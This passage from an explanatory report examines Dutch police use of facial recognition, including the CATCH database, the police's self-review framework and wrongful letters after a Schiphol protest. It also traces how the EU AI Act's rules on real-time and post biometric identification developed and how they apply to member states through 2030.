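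In a letter to parliament of 17 December, *Verkenning technische inrichting CATCH-vreemdelingen* (2025), Van Weel, by then minister of asylum and migration, conceded that copying everyone's photograph into a separate database had no legal basis and was neither necessary nor proportionate. The law allowed the authorities to pass photographs to the police, he wrote, but it was not clear enough to justify the copying. A year earlier, as justice minister, he had referred parliament to his predecessor's answers for the legal basis.

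Van Weel kept the system running. He wrote that the police rarely used it, but that it had identified unknown suspects of serious crimes in several investigations, and some victims. He added that the police had no other way to compare a suspect's face with those of foreign nationals. He preferred to build the search function into the immigration register, which would make the separate copy unnecessary, and expected to report the outcome in the last quarter of 2026. Vrij Nederland's *Overheid schendt eigen wet en verzamelt miljoenen pasfoto’s* (2026) found in May that the database was still in operation.

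Van Weel's proposal would answer the objection to the extra copy, but not the one about nationality. The police could still search the faces of millions of innocent foreigners, but not those of innocent Dutch citizens. The proposal also depends on the register deleting old photographs. The government admitted in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) that it had not always destroyed biometric data on time, partly because it does not always know when somebody has left the country.

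### The police review themselves

The police wanted to use facial recognition beyond CATCH. In 2019 the justice minister forbade them to put other facial recognition into operation without proper safeguards and a legal and ethical review. The police responded by writing the review themselves. The resulting *Inzetkader Gezichtsherkenningstechnologie Politie* (Buil, Knops and Zoetekouw, 2023) openly states its aim of turning the minister's "no" into a reasoned "yes, if", and acknowledges that facial recognition had no explicit legal basis.

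The framework requires officers who want to use the technology to answer ten questions, including how serious the offence is, whether it has already happened, what the alternatives are and who owns the camera. They need fresh approval for every deployment, even to move the same equipment to another street. But an internal police committee assesses the plans, and the chief of police makes the final decision.

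On 12 April 2023, Houwing and Maaike Zeeuw of Amnesty International criticised this arrangement in a joint submission to parliament (Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International, 2023). They argued that the police can judge whether a technology is useful to them, but only parliament and the public can decide whether society should accept it. They asked parliament to stop the experiments, get more information from the minister, and demand safeguards and a legal basis before the police went any further. They also wanted a ban on facial recognition that captures the faces of large numbers of people without any suspicion, which they believed no law could make acceptable.

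In a footnote to the submission, Houwing and Zeeuw excluded the use of facial recognition against an individual suspect from its scope, adding that this did not mean they accepted it without further conditions. An ordinary CATCH search is a use of this kind. The submission is therefore good evidence that Houwing objected to mass scanning and police self-regulation, but it does not show that she wanted the criminal database abolished.

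By the end of 2023 the police had received six applications for new uses under the framework and had approved at least one, called FaceF1nder. Bits of Freedom used the Dutch freedom of information law to request two documents about them: the data protection impact assessment, which examines a project's risks beforehand, and the advice of the police's internal privacy officer.

Houwing told the data protection authority that neither existed, in a signed letter of 22 March 2024 for Bits of Freedom (2024). Correspondence the police released showed that nobody had informed the privacy officer, who had to ask. Houwing called the use of the technology undemocratic, because it had no explicit legal basis and parliament had never debated whether it was acceptable. The police pointed to the safeguards of criminal procedure, but she noted that many cases never reach a judge. She asked the authority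 to protect people's rights against the practice and to investigate the position of internal oversight.

This is probably Houwing's strongest criticism of the police, because it does not depend on how dangerous facial recognition is. A committee that approves a new use without the privacy officer's advice has failed at a fairly basic task, even by the standards of the technology's supporters.

It is unclear whether the authority acted on the letter. In December 2024 Van Weel told parliament that CATCH was the only system the police were using and that the review committee knew of no experiments. He did not mention FaceF1nder, so the police may have dropped it or finished with it by then. He also saw no objection to new uses without an explicit legal basis, provided the police took the required precautions, such as an impact assessment, which they had previously skipped. CATCH itself does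 have an impact assessment, according to the Algorithm Register.

### The letters after the Schiphol protest

A protest against private jets at Schiphol airport shows how post identification can go wrong. In January 2024 the border police, a separate force, used facial recognition on photographs of the demonstration and images from social media, then carried out additional checks. DutchNews.nl's *Amnesty wants ban on facial recognition to identify protesters* reported that at least seven people received letters warning of prosecution although they could prove they had been elsewhere.

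One of them, Kirsten Verdel, had been at a wedding and had never joined a climate protest. She told DutchNews.nl that she had not found out who had picked her out, how they had done it, or which databases held information about her.

The software may not be to blame for all seven letters, since the mistakes may have arisen in the later checks. It is also unclear whether the border police used CATCH. But people had checked the results, and innocent people still received threatening letters. A human check protects a suspect only if the person doing it is prepared to doubt the computer's result. Nobody had explained the identification to Verdel, so she could not challenge it.

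In answer to questions about Amnesty's report on camera surveillance, Van Weel said that the police did not use facial recognition to identify demonstrators, but that they could use it afterwards to identify demonstrators suspected of an offence. He presumably meant that the police do not identify people merely for protesting. This is an important limit, but someone considering joining a demonstration cannot know beforehand whether the police will find an offence in the footage.

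### Where the law stands in late 2026

The use of CATCH on criminal suspects still rests on general rules about police data. Van Weel argued that the lack of an *explicit* legal basis does not mean there is none. He cited articles 8 and 11 of the Police Data Act, which allow the police to compare data automatically, while the police's entry in the Algorithm Register cites article 13. Both can be right, because the articles cover different steps. But it is not a good sign that citizens have to piece together the police's power to search for a face from several articles that do not mention faces.

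The government that took office in 2024 promised modern legislation on facial recognition. In December 2024 Van Weel said his ministry was still exploring a firmer legal basis for the existing, non-live use as part of its work on the AI Act. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have sent parliament a bill on police facial recognition.

The government proposed to write the conditions for releasing foreign nationals' photographs into the Aliens Act, including the magistrate's authorisation, but kept the CATCH copy out of that bill. It then prepared another bill under which the power to take foreign nationals' biometrics would lapse after five years. The Council of State advised on this second bill in June (Raad van State, 2026).

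Some members of parliament want the police to use more AI. On 10 November 2026, Mathlouti and Struijs asked for an overview of the police's existing AI applications and how they could be scaled up (*Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen*, 2026).

In 2023, Houwing and Zeeuw also criticised the police for monitoring people online without any suspicion. The justice ministry announced on 4 December, in *Kabinet stuurt wet voor online informatievergaring bij ernstige ordeverstoringen naar Tweede Kamer* (2026), that the government was sending parliament a bill on this practice. The bill would let the police gather information online, under the mayor's authority, when there are signs of serious public disorder such as riots.

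## The AI Act: what the campaigners asked for and what the law says, 2021 to 2026

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a ban on facial recognition, but it was much narrower than the Reclaim Your Face campaign wanted. It applied only to police identifying people in public spaces in real time, and it had exceptions. The campaigners wanted the ban to cover identification from recorded images too, and to apply to companies and city councils.

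The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024.

| Text | Real-time use by police | Post identification | Private users | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
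| Commission, 2021 | Ban with exceptions | High-risk, no ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Council, 2022 | Ban with exceptions | High-risk, no ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Parliament, 2023 | Full ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's permission | Full ban on real-time use in public space | Ban on emotion recognition |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban with exceptions | High-risk, with some extra rules | Outside the ban | Border control does not count as public space |

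The Act permits "high-risk" systems under conditions such as human oversight. The Dutch government noted in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2021) that the Commission's proposal classed remote biometric systems as high-risk.

Parliament's position came closest to what the campaigners wanted, but negotiators dropped most of its additions. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* describes three days of negotiations that ended without Parliament's full ban. The final Act is much closer to the Council's position on remote identification.

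### The Commission's letter to the Dutch Senate

In late 2021 the Dutch Senate wrote to the Commission about gaps in the proposal. The Commission's answer did not reassure Bits of Freedom, which responded in February 2022 with *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need*. The response has no named author and uses "we".

The Commission had argued that European privacy law already restricted the use of biometric data, but less strictly for the police. Some member states had passed laws to fill in the rules for police and others had not, so the Commission wanted the same rules for police across the EU. Bits of Freedom conceded that this argument had some merit. It supports a European rule but not exceptions to a ban, because a complete ban would also have treated all police forces equally.

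Bits of Freedom also thought the Commission's proposal was incomplete because it allowed post identification. It mentioned the risk that somebody could tamper with recorded images before the software analyses them.

The Commission had also listed some benefits of biometric technology. Emotion recognition might help blind and neurodivergent people, and other systems could warn drivers who were falling asleep or estimate the age of children who play games online. Bits of Freedom found the idea noble but the technology full of errors. It wrote that such systems recognised people of colour poorly and that there was no credible scientific basis for reading emotions from a face. People from different cultures also express their emotions differently.

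The EU's lawmakers later shared these doubts about emotion recognition. The European Parliament and Council's final text mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and, like Bits of Freedom, points to differences between cultures. But Bits of Freedom could have replied more simply that none of the Commission's examples requires the system to identify anyone. A car can wake its driver without identifying her, so the EU could have allowed all of these uses and still banned remote identification.

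### A tennis match with a delay

In November 2022 a speaker for Bits of Freedom told an audience in the European Parliament that "real-time" was too fuzzy to base a ban on. The speaker gave the example of a tennis match broadcast with a 50-second delay in case something goes wrong. Viewers would still call it live, but some technologists would not, and the speaker thought both would be right.

The final Act deals with this example fairly well. Its definition of real-time identification includes "limited short delays", and its introduction adds that nobody should be able to get around the rules by adding a minor delay. A 50-second pause would therefore almost certainly not let the police avoid the rules. The Act does not say when a delay becomes significant, though, so a delay of ten minutes or an hour might be harder to classify.

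The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that they rule out artificial "minor" delays and accept that one device may identify people both in real time and afterwards. A regulator who inspects a camera system therefore cannot tell from the equipment alone whether its use is legal.

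The speaker's other objections would apply even if the line were clear. If the police may not analyse footage live but may do so later, camera operators have a reason to store more of it. The speaker said only that one could argue this, and gave no evidence that it had happened. It seems plausible, though data protection law limits how long operators may keep footage.

A delay also does little to protect the people in the footage. Dutch cities are full of public and private cameras, and the speaker warned that allowing post identification would turn each into a potential biometric identifier. The police could then find out how many other demonstrations an arrested protester had attended in the past month, or which other sources a journalist had met. Live identification can provide this information only if somebody has stored its earlier results.

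Finally, the speaker predicted that authorities would interpret any vague wording in the way most harmful to the most vulnerable, naming people of colour, residents with a migrant background and politically active protesters. Nobody could check this prediction in 2022, but a Hungarian law later provided a test.

### The Dutch government's "no, unless"

The Dutch government shared many of the campaigners' concerns. In October 2021 three ministers wrote to parliament that they shared the concerns of the EU data protection authorities that had called for a ban, but they still opposed an absolute ban.

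The ministers argued that European law normally leaves room for a proportionality test and that absolute bans, such as the one on torture, are the exception. A complete ban on these systems would also rule out lawful uses, so the government preferred specific bans on the principle of "no, unless".

Most fundamental rights do work this way, but that does not mean every law has to leave room for case-by-case decisions. A legislature can weigh the interests once, when it writes a ban. The final Act does this with untargeted face scraping, which it prohibits without listing exceptions.

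Shortly before Parliament voted in June 2023, the foundation AMBER Alert Europe warned that the new law would make it harder to find missing children. Two days after the vote, the MP Van Haga asked the justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, to stop the law. The minister replied in *Vragen van het lid Van Haga* (Van Haga and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2023) that a total ban was undesirable and that the police should be able to use real-time identification in exceptional cases, such as an immediate threat of a terrorist attack or an urgent search for a missing child. She added that the exceptions should not be too broad, since the coalition agreement allowed facial recognition only under strict legal limits and control.

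This is the strongest case for exceptions, because it relies on a few emergencies in which most people would probably want the police to use any tool they have. Its weakness is that the final exceptions cover more than emergencies.

### What the police may do in real time

Article 5 prohibits real-time remote identification in public space for law enforcement, except to search for certain victims of crime and missing persons, to prevent certain threats, and to find people suspected or convicted of certain crimes.

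Under the Act, a threat to someone's life or safety must be "specific, substantial and imminent", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, but a threat of a terrorist attack need only be "genuine and foreseeable". Houwing warned in 2020 that a power limited to terrorism depends on whom the government calls a terrorist, and the looser test makes that warning more relevant.

The exception for suspects does not require an emergency, but the crime must be listed in an annex and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The lawmakers based the list on the 32 offences of the European arrest warrant.

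Police can use the cameras at a railway station to find a kidnapped child only if their country has passed a law that allows it. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, then get permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. They must limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary, and notify two regulators each time they use the system.

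In an emergency they may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may never base a decision that harms someone solely on the system's output.

These are serious safeguards, and they would prevent a permanent network of cameras that identifies everyone who walks past. The Act also limits police use of the system to confirming the identity of a specific target. But the cameras at the station would still scan every traveller, so Houwing's objection to such searches remains.

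The ban does solve one problem that had worried Houwing, which was that the older directive left room to argue about what is "strictly necessary". The Act takes precedence over that test for real-time police use, so a police force can no longer rely on the directive to use the technology outside the Act's exceptions.

The rules are not quite as uniform across the EU as the Commission wanted. Each member state decides whether to use the exceptions and may adopt stricter laws. Under special arrangements in the EU treaties, Denmark is not bound by the police rules on real-time and post identification, and Ireland is exempt from them in some areas of police and judicial cooperation.

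### The looser rules for recorded images

The police may use post identification to search for any criminal suspect, however minor the offence, as long as the search is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, requires them to request permission, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review.

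Police need no permission for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they base it on objective facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who has a picture of an unknown thief and wants a name is seeking an initial identification. Most ordinary searches in CATCH, the Dutch police's face database, would therefore probably need no permission, although CATCH was the speech's main example of what the law should stop.

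The rule is more useful for the speaker's question about the arrested protester. The police already know who he is, so they would need permission to look for him in footage of other demonstrations. The search would also have to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and curiosity about his politics would not be enough. The journalist's sources have less protection, because leaking a document can be a crime, and an investigation into the leak would provide the required link to an offence.

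Article 26(10) also forbids the police to use post identification "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence", a criminal case, a threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. It is unclear whether a search must be both untargeted and without such a link to be illegal. If one demonstrator breaks a window, the police could argue that this is enough of a link to scan everyone in the footage. A court might well reject this, since the search must also be strictly necessary, but the speaker had warned about this kind of vagueness.

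The police must record each use in the case file and send annual reports to the regulators. The record could help people challenge a false match, if they or their lawyers get to see the file.

### Shops, borders and secret services

A supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls outside the ban on real-time identification, even though shops count as public space under the Act. The GDPR still applies, and according to the Act's introduction, national regulators have already used it to prohibit such systems. The campaigners had wanted a ban that explicitly covered companies because they did not trust regulators to enforce the GDPR, so they got very little of what they wanted on this point.

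The Act does more about companies that collect faces online, as Clearview AI did. It bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. This is a clear gain for the campaigners, but the ban is worded to cover building such a database, and it is less clear whether it also covers a customer who only searches one.

The rules are weaker at borders. The Act excludes border control areas from its definition of public space, so the ban on real-time identification does not apply there. An airport can contain both public space and border control areas, so a traveller may lose the ban's protection on the way to passport control. Police, border and asylum authorities may also use information systems to identify a person who is present at an identity check and cannot or will not prove who they are. They do not need prior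 permission under the Act.

The difference is clearest in emotion recognition. The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, partly because of the imbalance of power there. But the Act allows these systems in policing and border control, as EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) points out. An asylum seeker has even less power in front of a border guard than an employee has in front of a manager, and the scientific basis for the technology is no stronger at the border. The description of these systems as pseudo-scientific "mind-reading" is EDRi's, not Houwing's.

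Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on whether the user is a public body or a company. The Act applies if the police borrow a secret service's system to catch burglars. It does not apply when the service uses the same system for national security, even if the manufacturer has to comply with the Act because it also sells the system to the police.

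The Dutch secret services, the AIVD and the MIVD, can therefore use live facial recognition for national security without breaking the AI Act, although they still need a basis in Dutch law. Houwing's work on them concerns an area the Act leaves almost entirely to national parliaments.

### Hungary and Belgium

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. They restricted LGBTQ demonstrations and extended police facial recognition from offences punishable by detention to all minor offences. The police could now use it to identify people who attended a banned Pride march or jaywalked. Budapest Pride went ahead in June despite the ban.

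Four civil liberties groups argued in EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that this was illegal. In their view, identification counts as real-time if it is fast enough to affect how people behave at the event. The Hungarian system compares still images, such as those from security cameras, with a government database. Although this resembles "post" identification, done after the event, the police have a direct connection to the system, and the groups expected it to identify people during a protest.

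This is a sensible reading of the ban's purpose, but the Act only refers to a "significant delay", and a government could reply that its officers upload pictures taken earlier. Using the system against jaywalkers is plainly illegal if it counts as real-time, because jaywalking falls far below the four-year threshold, but that threshold doesn't apply to post identification. Parliament's version would have made the classification much less important, because it limited post identification to serious crimes. The speaker in 2022 was right that a great deal would depend on a vague word and that protesters would be among the first affected.

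In Belgium, Van Tigchelt (2024), in *tot invoeging van een nieuw artikel in het Wetboek van Strafvordering*, proposed a bill that would let the police use real-time identification under the conditions the Act sets for exceptions. He regarded the Act as fairly restrictive for the authorities and blamed strong pressure from privacy advocates in the European Parliament. He noted that telecommunications officials had prepared the Council's position and justice officials had joined the negotiations only later.

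EDRi had predicted that the Act could become a blueprint for biometric mass surveillance, and Van Tigchelt wrote that his bill followed the text of the Act as closely as possible. This partly supports EDRi's prediction, but the Act does not itself authorise live facial recognition. If a national parliament passes no law allowing it, the ban applies in that country without exceptions. EDRi also saw this as an opportunity, and planned to fight the exceptions country by country.

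The Netherlands had argued in Brussels for exceptions, but as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have proposed a law to use them. Until parliament passes one, the Dutch police may not use real-time identification in public spaces, even to look for a missing child.

### A delay until 2027, or 2030

The rules for post identification were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement covers Article 26, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows.

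The delay does not affect the ban on real-time identification, which has applied since February 2025. But it makes the dispute over the Hungarian system more important. For now, a government that successfully argues that its system is "post" rather than real-time identification avoids both the ban and the rules on permission, and is bound only by the older data protection laws.

Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring a system into compliance if it is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards. The police have used CATCH since 2016, so unless they redesign it, the Act's rules on post identification may not apply to it until August 2030.
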